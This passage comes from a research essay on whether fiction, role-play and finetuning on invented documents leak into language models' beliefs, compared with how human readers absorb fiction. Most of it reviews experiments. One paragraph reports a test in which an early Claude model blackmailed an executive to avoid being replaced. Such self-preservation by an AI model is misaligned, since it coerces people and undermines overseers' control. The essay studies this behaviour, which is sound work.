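| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
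| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

Persuasion seems to change answers more than reading does, but the difference may partly come from the topics. The debates and persuasion were about moral dilemmas and whether to answer risky requests, while the reading and research were about political questions such as gun control. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

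The changes aren't necessarily errors, because none of the questions was a simple matter of fact, and a model given a good argument about a moral dilemma perhaps ought to change its answer. Some of GPT-5's changes may have been toward caution, since Geng and colleagues report that Claude often refused risky requests and persuaded its partner that they were harmful. As in the chakras conversation, a model that has defended one side for ten rounds and then gives that side's answer may also just be continuing the role.

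Models' stated beliefs changed early in the conversations, but their behaviour kept changing as the conversations grew longer. When models read political texts, their stated beliefs usually moved toward the text's side. Geng and colleagues masked up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to the survey questions, but this didn't consistently reduce the change. A text's general slant may therefore influence a model even without the passages that argue the point. This could matter for novels, which often convey an outlook without arguing for it, but the experiment used no fiction.

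### Whether a label keeps fiction out of factual answers

A user can also paste fiction into a conversation, and models are easily influenced by text in their context. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), adding false statements cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on factual questions from 79 to 22 per cent. Adding true statements also lowered accuracy, though by less, so the falsity of the statements doesn't explain the whole drop.

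Naming the source should help, since an encyclopedia deserves more trust than fan fiction. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) checked whether models act on this difference. They invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, and had GPT-4o write about them in the style of various sources. In one fan-fiction passage, a worried mother recalls that a disability institute has a budget of $9.5 billion. They gave each document a web address, such as one at fanfiction.net, and told models to ignore untrustworthy sources.

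The models are now old, but the results still show that failure rates depend heavily on the task. The figures below are the percentage of cases in which the fan fiction caused a model to fail.

| Model | Fan fiction is the only source of an answer | Fan fiction contradicts an encyclopedia | Model summarises both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 24.3 | 29.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
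| o4-mini | 96.7 | 2.3 | 33.5 |
| o3 | 99.8 | 2.8 | 48.7 |

When the encyclopedia and the fan fiction gave different figures, the models that reason before answering nearly always used the encyclopedia's, so they could evidently tell which source was better. But when only the fan fiction contained an answer, most of these models gave it instead of saying that they didn't know. Nearly all of these answers came from the story, since a model could hardly have guessed an invented agency's budget without it.

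Some of these failures may not be leaks. Ahdritz and Kleiman counted a failure whenever a model didn't abstain, so an answer such as "$9.5 billion, according to a fan-fiction story" would count even though it attributes the figure to fiction. The summaries are better evidence of leaks. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is "creative writing, not a factual source", but still wrote in its summary that the agency might run a "Climate Resilience Grant Program", which existed only in the story.

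More recently, Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, put a wrong answer before each of 500 multiple-choice questions and varied only its label, using labels such as "Reference:" or "Example:". GPT-5.5 chose the wrong answer 96 per cent of the time when the label was "Instruction:", 80 per cent for "Reference:", 72 per cent with no label, and 11 per cent for "Example:". The other three models also chose the wrong answer least often under "Example:", as the comparison below shows.

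| Model | "Instruction:" | No label | "Example:" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.6% | 72.4% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 44.6% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.2% | 61.0% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.4% | 73.4% | 32.0% |

Without any planted answer, GPT-5.5 got 14.6 per cent of the questions wrong. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong options, it would have picked the planted one about 1.6 per cent of the time. The "Example:" heading therefore removed most of the effect but left a leak of around 10 percentage points. The high figure for "Instruction:" may reflect following instructions more than belief, because a model could treat "the answer is (B)" under that heading as an order.

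Zhu and colleagues also put one label inside another. GPT-5.5 adopted the wrong answer 83 per cent of the time when the label was "Reference:" alone, but only 28 per cent of the time when that label was inside an "Example:". The nesting resembles a character in a novel quoting a textbook, and the result suggests that the outer frame has a considerable effect. Labels mattered less when the wrong answer appeared in a short passage of text. When GPT-5.5 had to work out an arithmetic problem for itself, it never adopted a wrong solution from the prompt.

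Zhu and colleagues report no results for a label such as "Fiction:". The label "Example:" is similar in that it doesn't present a statement as true, but it may also suggest that the statement is about a different question. A model would then be right to ignore the statement for a reason unrelated to pretence.

These labels worked much better than the warnings that Slocum and colleagues attached to training documents, probably because a label in the prompt is still in the model's context when it answers, whereas a label on a training document is not.

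### What survives the conversation

Most of these effects should end with the conversation, because they depend on the context. However, *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that a product may keep records outside the model, such as user profiles, and add parts of them to later prompts. If the product has stored nothing from a role-play, the model receives no information about the vampire or the chakras when the user starts a new chat.

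In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) tested how far a fresh start restores a model's knowledge. They chose factual questions that each model could answer correctly in two different wordings. A user then insisted on a false answer for up to four turns, finally appealing to authority. As soon as the model accepted the falsehood, the researchers saved the conversation and continued it in several separate ways.

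Llama 3.2 3B accepted the false answer to 96 per cent of the questions. When the researchers asked again, it was right only 8 per cent of the time in the same conversation, but 89 per cent in a new one. The wording differed between these two tests. With the same wording, it answered 16 of 46 questions correctly after the full conversation and 42 of 46 after only the original question and a neutral reply. The knowledge was still in the model's weights, but the conversation had made it hard to retrieve.

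Other models recovered without starting a new conversation. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model accepted the falsehood almost as often as Llama, but gave the right answer every time when asked again in the same conversation. So a model's agreement with a user can last only one reply. Dutta and colleagues tested mostly small models and used ordinary disagreement rather than fiction, but the same reasoning about weights and context applies to role-play.

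Stored memories could carry a fictional claim into later conversations. According to *PersistBench* (2026), assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can extract memories from past conversations, and they seem to add them to the start of new ones. The paper tests how memories distort replies to unrelated requests, from an irrelevant mention to a badly wrong answer. It shows that memories can cause problems in conversations where they don't fit, but this isn't yet evidence about fiction.

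Suppose a user plays a sailor who is allergic to penicillin, and the system saves the note "User is allergic to penicillin" without recording that it came from a game. Months later, when the user asks about treatment for an infection, the model could treat the note as a fact about the real person. One memory prompt reproduced in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) would make this mistake harder to notice, because it describes memories as "facts, preferences, or contextual information" and instructs the model to stay consistent with them and use them naturally without listing them.

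Some systems save fictional content deliberately. *MOOM* (2025) describes a tool that extracts plot and character details from very long role-plays to keep the story consistent. A prompt in *AUGUSTUS* (2025) gives a model a permanent record of its persona, which the model can edit. Users who return to the same story want this continuity. It becomes a leak only if the record also shapes answers outside the story. These designs make that possible but are not evidence that it happens.

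The summaries that replace the early part of a long conversation have a similar weakness. A summary might include "the town's well is poisoned" but omit that the town is imaginary. Ding and colleagues' coding sessions show that summaries can carry over a model's tone, but they don't show the same for false claims from a story.

Training on transcripts could make a change permanent, because it alters the weights. The evidence so far suggests that the result depends on how the transcripts present the pretence. When Slocum and colleagues trained models on conversations, an explicit instruction to pretend kept the models from adopting the false claims. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a more intensive method had a deeper effect than their 300 answers in character. They trained Llama to prefer the character's responses to its usual ones and to describe itself as the character. Llama then defended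 the character's false beliefs 62 per cent of the time, and its activations shifted slightly toward representing them as true. But they kept the instruction to play the character during these tests, so they did not measure whether Llama retained the beliefs when it answered as the ordinary Assistant.

The change was larger in models trained on bad medical advice, which involved no character or pretence. After this training, Llama defended false claims 56 per cent of the time, including some far from medicine, such as the denial of historical atrocities. Its activations also moved further toward treating such denials as true than they had toward treating the historical figures' beliefs as true. Training on role-play transcripts without their opening instructions might have a similar effect, because nothing in them would show that the assistant was pretending. Researchers could test this by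 training two copies of a model on the same role-plays, one with the opening instructions and one without, and asking both about the real world.

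## Whether the human and the model cases are the same phenomenon

A reader who thinks Wilmington is the capital of Delaware and a language model that says to bake cakes at 450°F have both absorbed a made-up claim, but that doesn't show that the same thing went wrong in both. Invented content can reach a model through a conversation or through training, and these two routes differ from each other almost as much as either differs from reading a novel.

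| | People and stories | Role-play in a conversation | Training on invented documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the content is marked as fiction | A cover, a stage or a shared understanding | An instruction that stays in the context | Usually not at all, though some experiments add a notice |
| Where it is stored | One continuing memory | The context | The weights |
| What ends the pretence | The book or game ends, and the person knows it | A new instruction or a new conversation | Nothing, since there was usually no pretence |
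| How the effect changes with time | Feelings usually fade, while false beliefs last for weeks and may grow | It changes with each message, not with the clock | It stays the same until somebody trains the model again |
| What reduces it | Checking each claim while reading | A label beside the claim, a reminder or a fresh start | An instruction to pretend during training, or contrary evidence when the model answers |

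### Knowing that it is fiction

Someone who opens a thriller knows it is fiction, whereas ordinary SDF is closer to false testimony than to fiction. If ordinary SDF were the only evidence from training, the comparison with fiction would fail.

The two cases look more alike when models are trained on documents labelled as false or fictional. According to the news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, researchers trained models on documents that denied the false claims they contained, in some cases many times over. They also presented the documents as fiction, or as the work of an unreliable source such as a debunked conspiracy website. The models still came to believe the claims, one of which seems to have been that the singer Ed Sheeran won the Olympic 100 metres in 2024. When a user who runs the distance in 12 seconds asked whether they or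 Sheeran would win a race, models answered that Sheeran would, "by a massive margin". Even with specific corrections, such as a statement that Noah Lyles won the gold medal, the average rate of belief across six claims was 39.9 per cent.

So a model, like a reader, can acquire a false belief from a document labelled as fiction, but probably for a different reason. A reader can't tell from the word "novel" on a cover which background details the novelist invented, whereas these notices were extremely clear. Training doesn't automatically discount a sentence because an earlier one labelled it false. The researchers call this failure "negation neglect". In an online discussion of it, one commenter concludes that SDF works for surprising reasons and may therefore become less reliable in future models.

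People neglect negation too, but they do so while looking at the negated words, whereas a model does so when training turns text into weights. In Rozin's experiments, people understood a label reading "not poison" and still disliked the drink. A model seems to handle a denial well while reading it. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, identified patterns in the activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion words. In the early layers, a phrase about feeling an emotion and a phrase about *not* feeling it produced similar activity at the emotion word. By the late layers, which have more to do with the coming reply, the activity for the negated phrase had dropped almost to zero.

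### How models represent familiar and unfamiliar fiction

Training text usually includes a lot of discussion of famous stories, and models distinguish these stories from fact more reliably than they do new inventions. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* tested this in 21 models. The researchers asked the models whether true statements, such as that the city of Surat is in India, were "true", "false" or "neither". They then asked again after giving the models a list of 100 statements that are neither true nor false of the real world. Some lists came from existing fiction ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean"), and others used names that no model was likely to have seen ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates").

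The unfamiliar lists generally made models withdraw more of their earlier correct answers than the familiar ones did, often more than half. To repeat the comparison on the models' internal activity, the researchers retrained a probe with either the fictional or the invented statements labelled as true, then counted how many real truths it rejected. The probe tended to reject more after training on the invented statements, though the difference was clearer in the models' answers.

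Sutradhar and Roger similarly found that ordinary SDF made models much more likely to call newly invented things real but hardly changed their answers about Hogwarts. People also know that unicorns are fictional without remembering who told them. Both people and models have trouble with fiction they haven't met before, which includes any new novel. But a model that stops affirming that Surat is in India after 100 lines about Norminsk and similar places has not absorbed anything from the list. It may just have become more likely to answer "neither".

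### A claim without its source

The strongest parallel is that people and models can both retain a claim without keeping track of its source, so the reason to doubt it is missing when they later answer a question. A reader may remember the claim that Wilmington is the capital of Delaware but forget that it came from a fictional character. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained models on definitions marked as reliable or unreliable, the marks affected how much the models learned, but a probe couldn't detect them afterwards in the models' activations.

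People, however, also use claims whose source they remember, as Rapp's participants did. In this they resemble a model reading documents in its context much more than a model trained on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, recognised fan fiction as unreliable and still used it in a summary. Human readers are prone both to forgetting a source and to ignoring one they remember, while models lose the source mainly in training and ignore it mainly in conversation.

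This division follows from how a model stores information. A person has one memory, which takes in the story, supplies the facts she could check it against, and records that it was a story. She can forget that a claim came from a story and still remember the claim. In a conversation, the model's context contains both the story and the label marking it as fiction, and the model loses both at once. Training can put the claim into the weights without the label from the start. In neither case does the model start with both and gradually lose one.

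The closest match to human forgetting may therefore be in the notes that some chatbots save between conversations, outside the model itself. A system that saved the make-believe sailor's allergy as the user's own would keep the claim without its source. This loss would happen in a single step, but the later error would look much like the reader's.

### Endings, time and remedies

Two children can end a pretend tea party by agreeing that it is over, and though they remember the game, they don't have to keep rereading it. When a user tells a model that the game is over, the whole role-play is still in its context. This may be why an exchange in which Gemma criticised its own earlier claims about chakras only partly restored its representation of the truth. Starting a new conversation removes the role-play more completely than a person could forget a game. But if a model learns the wrong oven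 temperature in training, nothing later marks that lesson as part of a game.

A model's weights don't change with time, so a model left unused for two weeks gives the same answers as before. The nearest equivalent to a reader's gradual forgetting would be further training on unrelated text. Researchers could then test whether the model had lost the claim, the warning attached to it, or neither. In a conversation, the number and content of the messages matter, not the time that passes.

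The remedies also differ. Readers can protect themselves by checking each claim, but a model in training has no comparable chance to reject a sentence before learning from it, so either another program or the people who choose the documents must do the checking. Appel and Richter suggested testing readers with a reminder just before the question. When Slocum and colleagues told finetuned models that they had just learned something false, the models mostly kept the claim, but that reminder didn't name the claim or the documents, so a more specific one might work better.

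Plausibility matters in both cases. Readers take more beliefs from realistic stories than from fantastic ones, and synthetic document finetuning (SDF) implants a plausible election result more firmly than a new law of gravity. This similarity is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it looks, because any system that combines new information with old will resist claims that conflict with much of the old.

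### Feelings without a body

Nichols and Stich suspected that pretence and belief share a "code", so the emotions respond to both. Claude has something similar, because emotion patterns drawn from stories about invented people also affect what the Assistant does. To find the pattern for each emotion, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion, and averaged the model's activity over them. In one test, the Assistant learns that a new system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. In tests of this kind, strengthening the "desperate" pattern made blackmail more common, and strengthening the "calm" pattern made it less common.

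The model doesn't seem to have separate patterns for fictional characters and for itself. The researchers found nearly the same patterns in dialogues between a user and the Assistant, in dialogues between "Person 1" and "Person 2", and in stories the Assistant told. These shared patterns make it possible for a story to affect the Assistant's later behaviour, but they don't show that any story has.

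A feeling can outlast its cause only if some internal state persists. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for such a state in a language model by training a classifier on dialogues in which a character's emotion was open, hidden or irrelevant to the topic. On new dialogues of the same kinds, it picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39 and 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of its training examples, and they found no good evidence of a state that persists whether or not the emotion matters to the current text.

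Earlier text can still affect later processing. Two versions of a message described the same anniversary party, but one began by saying that things had been really hard for the couple lately, and the other that things had been really good. The difference persisted in the later layers throughout the identical description, and the "happy" pattern was substantially stronger in the second version just before the reply. A model can produce this effect by attending to the earlier words, without being in a continuous mood.

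*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) measured how long such traces last in two small models. It used a probe to identify the emotion in a user's message from the model's activity at successive points in its reply, up to 400 tokens in. The probe became less accurate as the reply went on, and negative emotions remained detectable for longer than positive ones. The paper attributes this difference to assistants staying sympathetic for some time after bad news but acknowledging good news only briefly. If so, the probe was detecting a tone suited to the message more than a lingering feeling.

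Neither study measured what remained after a fictional scene ended, which is what matters for contagion. There seems to be no published measurement of an emotion-like state that persists in a model after a scene has ended. A viewer's heart can keep racing after she has stopped thinking about the film, but a model has no body to carry the feeling in this way. If someone deletes the scene from the context, it can't affect the next reply, and if the scene stays, the model can respond to it again however much time has passed.

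### If a model is always playing someone

Every comparison so far has assumed that a model has views outside the fiction, as a reader does. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) deny this in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They distinguish the simulator, which is a language model together with the procedure that picks its words, from the characters it produces. In their view, a character can seem to have beliefs and goals, but the simulator has none, and there is no authentic voice behind the characters.

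Shanahan and colleagues use the game of 20 questions to illustrate how they think a chatbot treats characters. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it, but a chatbot that hasn't written its choice down has not picked one. It gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, and when the player gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. Similarly, they think, a range of speakers is compatible with the conversation so far, and each new message narrows or shifts that range.

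If they are right, a model cannot have imaginative contagion as Gendler defined it, because it has no belief outside the pretence for the fiction to affect. An odd answer after a role-play would reflect only a change in the model's estimate of who is speaking.

Even a model's ability to tell truth from falsehood might depend on such estimates. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest that models learn what the more reliable writers on the internet have in common and can then write as one of them. In support, they report that a probe could predict whether an answer would be truthful before the model had written it. They also found that training a model on one set of facts made it more truthful about unrelated topics, as one would expect if the training had made it write more like a reliable person.

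### An invented example with two speakers

Suppose that a model has only two possible speakers, the Assistant and a medieval physician. When a user asks whether bleeding cures a fever, the physician says yes 95 per cent of the time and the Assistant 2 per cent. The model's answer depends on the weight *w* that it gives to the physician:

*P(yes) = w × 0.95 + (1 − w) × 0.02*

All the numbers here are made up. The physician's weight is small before any role-play and large during it, and a little of it remains after the user has ended the game.

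| Stage | Weight on the physician | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Before the role-play | 1% | 3% |
| During the role-play | 80% | 76% |
| After the user ends it | 10% | 11% |

The leak, measured as the difference before and after, is 8 percentage points. Yet neither the physician's belief in bloodletting nor the Assistant's opinion of it has changed.

A changed view could produce the same figure. Suppose the physician's weight returns to 1 per cent, but the role-play has raised the Assistant's own chance of saying yes from 2 to 10 per cent. The model again says yes 11 per cent of the time, so this question can't distinguish the two explanations. A question that never came up in the role-play can distinguish them. For example, the user might ask whether the Sun goes round the Earth. Suppose the physician again says yes 95 per cent of the time and the Assistant 2 per cent.

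| Chance of "yes" | Physician still has a weight of 10% | Assistant has changed its view of bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding cures a fever | 11% | 11% |
| The Sun goes round the Earth | 11% | 3% |
| The Sun goes round the Earth, when the model has just said yes to bleeding | 80% | 10% |

The last row differs most because the model's own answer is evidence about who is speaking. Once the model has endorsed bleeding, the physician becomes the more likely speaker, so the model is also more likely to give his answer about astronomy. This assumes that the model updates the weight it gives each speaker by Bayes' rule and that the two answers are otherwise unrelated. A real model has far more than two possible speakers, but the test would still work. An experimenter would ask pairs of questions after a role-play and check whether the odd answers tend to occur together.

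In some published results, models seem to acquire unrelated views as a bundle. After training on bad medical advice, models also defended the denial of historical atrocities. Neither view supports the other, but the same malicious or careless speaker might offer both. Human readers are clearly different, since somebody who picks up a false remedy from a novel does not start denying atrocities.

Sturgeon and colleagues, who tested those models, suggest instead that light training on a historical figure points the model to a character it already contains, while training on bad medical advice partly reshapes its view of the world. Part of their evidence is how training changes the direction in the model's activity that separates true statements from false ones. After the medical training, the new direction's similarity to the original was about 0.58, where 1 would mean no change. After light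 character training, it was between 0.82 and 0.97 in different comparisons. But after more intensive character training it was 0.40, so a large change in this direction doesn't by itself show whether the model has a new view of the world or has thoroughly learned a role.

### The Assistant as a default

Shanahan and colleagues restrict their account to base models, which developers have not yet trained to be assistants. They say it is unclear how that training affects their account, and that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down. Nearly all the models in the experiments on leaks have had this training.

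Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, accept that models learn to simulate many characters from their original training text. They propose that later training brings out and refines one of these, the Assistant. Experimenters can then use the Assistant as a reference point, comparing what it says before and after a role-play without first deciding whether anything exists behind it. Anthropic, where this account was developed, is confident that it captures an important part of how assistants behave but less sure how complete it is.

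The philosopher David Chalmers goes further. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* quotes him as saying, "Claude doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant." If so, the Assistant's views are Claude's views, and a vampire persona that persists after the game has displaced views Claude actually held. Jack Lindsey replied with a transcript in which John F. Kennedy gives his year of birth as 1917. The model can write Kennedy's lines just as it writes the Assistant's, yet it would be strange to say it has become Kennedy. A natural answer is that developers have trained the model at length to be the Assistant and never to be Kennedy, but that makes the difference one of degree.

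A default also has to be stable to be useful for measurement, but the Assistant's manner shifted during the long coding sessions, which involved no fiction.

### Knowledge that the characters share

A second reason to resist the objection is that some of a model's knowledge stays the same when its character changes. Sturgeon and colleagues placed statements on a scale where typical falsehoods score 0 and typical truths score 1. Training Llama on 300 answers in a historical figure's voice raised the scores of that figure's false beliefs by only 0.05. The more intensive character training raised them by about 0.12, and the bad medical advice raised the scores of false claims about historical evils by 0.28.

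The stable information also has some influence on what a character says. A character is more likely to give up a claim that the model represents as clearly false. The lightly trained models defended a false belief about 7 per cent of the time when it scored one standard deviation below average, and 27 per cent of the time when it scored one standard deviation above. The relationship is weak (a correlation of 0.21), but it appeared in 14 of the 15 characters.

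A sceptic can accept all this and still deny that it amounts to belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a model could name the capital of France because it stores that information, without any of its internal states being a state of knowledge. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) accepts talk of the knowledge encoded in a bare model, but thinks it misleading to attribute beliefs to something that does nothing until it is built into a larger system.

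But stored information is enough for contamination, as an example from the role-play account itself shows. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the World Cup in 2022, and which says that France are the champions. They describe the model as playing an honest, well-informed person from 2018, and they count its answer as the counterpart of a falsehood told in good faith, because the wrong information is in the weights. Similarly, the model that learned to bake cakes at 450°F is playing an honest Assistant, with the wrong temperature in its weights. Shanahan and colleagues also suggest that users can recognise such cases by having the model generate its reply again. An answer made up on the spot will vary, whereas one that comes from the weights will stay much the same.

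The objection therefore applies much more strongly to leaks from role-play than to leaks from training. Even if no character's beliefs are really the model's own, training on invented documents can corrupt the information that all the honest characters rely on.

### Belief by function

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer explains its behaviour well. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that anyone who gives this view some credence should take the possibility of beliefs in language models more seriously. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers uses the term "quasi-beliefs", which lets people discuss what a model treats as true without settling whether it really believes anything. Shanahan's position is closer to these views than it sounds. He writes that models "do not literally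 have beliefs", meaning that the word isn't always appropriate for a model even where it would be for a person who said the same thing. In his summary of the debate, he says that changes to these systems could gradually make more literal talk of belief legitimate.

A functional account needs a list of what beliefs do. Chasid (2025), in *On the Irreducibility of Attitudinal Imagining*, gives one to show that imagining is different from believing. Beliefs are correct or mistaken, and they rest on reasons or evidence, however bad. Contrary evidence creates tension and prompts people to reconsider their beliefs. Beliefs also guide action, including what people say when asked. By contrast, someone who suddenly imagines that two dice are chatting has made no mistake, needs no evidence and feels no conflict with what she knows about dice.

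The implanted claim about cakes passes most of these tests. It is mistaken, the model reconsiders it when a search returns the right temperature, and it determines how the model sets an oven. The false law of gravity does worse, because the model uses it to solve problems but marks it as an error in somebody else's text, with no sign of trying to reconcile the two. In a person, that would look more like a supposition adopted for an exercise than a belief. On a functional account, the same model can therefore believe one claim and not another, which neither "models have beliefs" nor "models only play roles" allows for.

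Comparing the two cases also requires deciding how much of a model's behaviour to count as evidence of what it believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, needed examples of models lying but often couldn't be sure they had any. Some prompts seem to change what a model takes to be true, so a model that contradicts its answer from another conversation may be honest in both. They also doubt whether a model that follows an instruction to play a deceiver intends to deceive anyone. They advise varying the situation, as one might with a dog that whines at the door and then goes out to play. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, it has probably just learned that whining gets the door opened and isn't trying to deceive the owner.

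Chalmers would locate the quasi-beliefs in the conversation. He argues that what a user talks to is best understood as a virtual entity tied to a thread of memory, not as the model or the hardware. On this view, a role-play can contaminate only the thread in which it took place, because a new chat is a new entity. A false claim learned in training would be present in every new entity from the start, so it would be more like a mistaken instinct than a belief picked up from a novel.

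### What the views predict

If fiction leaks into belief in both humans and models because the source of a claim is lost, then naming its source when asking about the claim should help both. A reader told "you read this in a thriller" and a model told which training document contained the claim should both reject the claim more often. A general warning that something they learned was false should help less.

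The role-play view predicts that after a conversation as the physician, a model's odd answers should match what he would say, even on subjects that never came up, and that it should not endorse falsehoods he would reject. The lightly trained historical characters fit this pattern. They defended the false beliefs of their own time in 14 per cent of cases, compared with only 0.5 per cent for false claims on the same topics that their contemporaries would have rejected.

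If the model instead now takes a claim to be true, the claim should still appear when the speaker changes. An experimenter could test this by asking for more fiction, since people bring their real beliefs into pretence and a model may do the same. For example, they could ask the model trained on the wrong oven temperature for a story about a French pastry chef, without mentioning temperatures, and check what temperature the chef uses.
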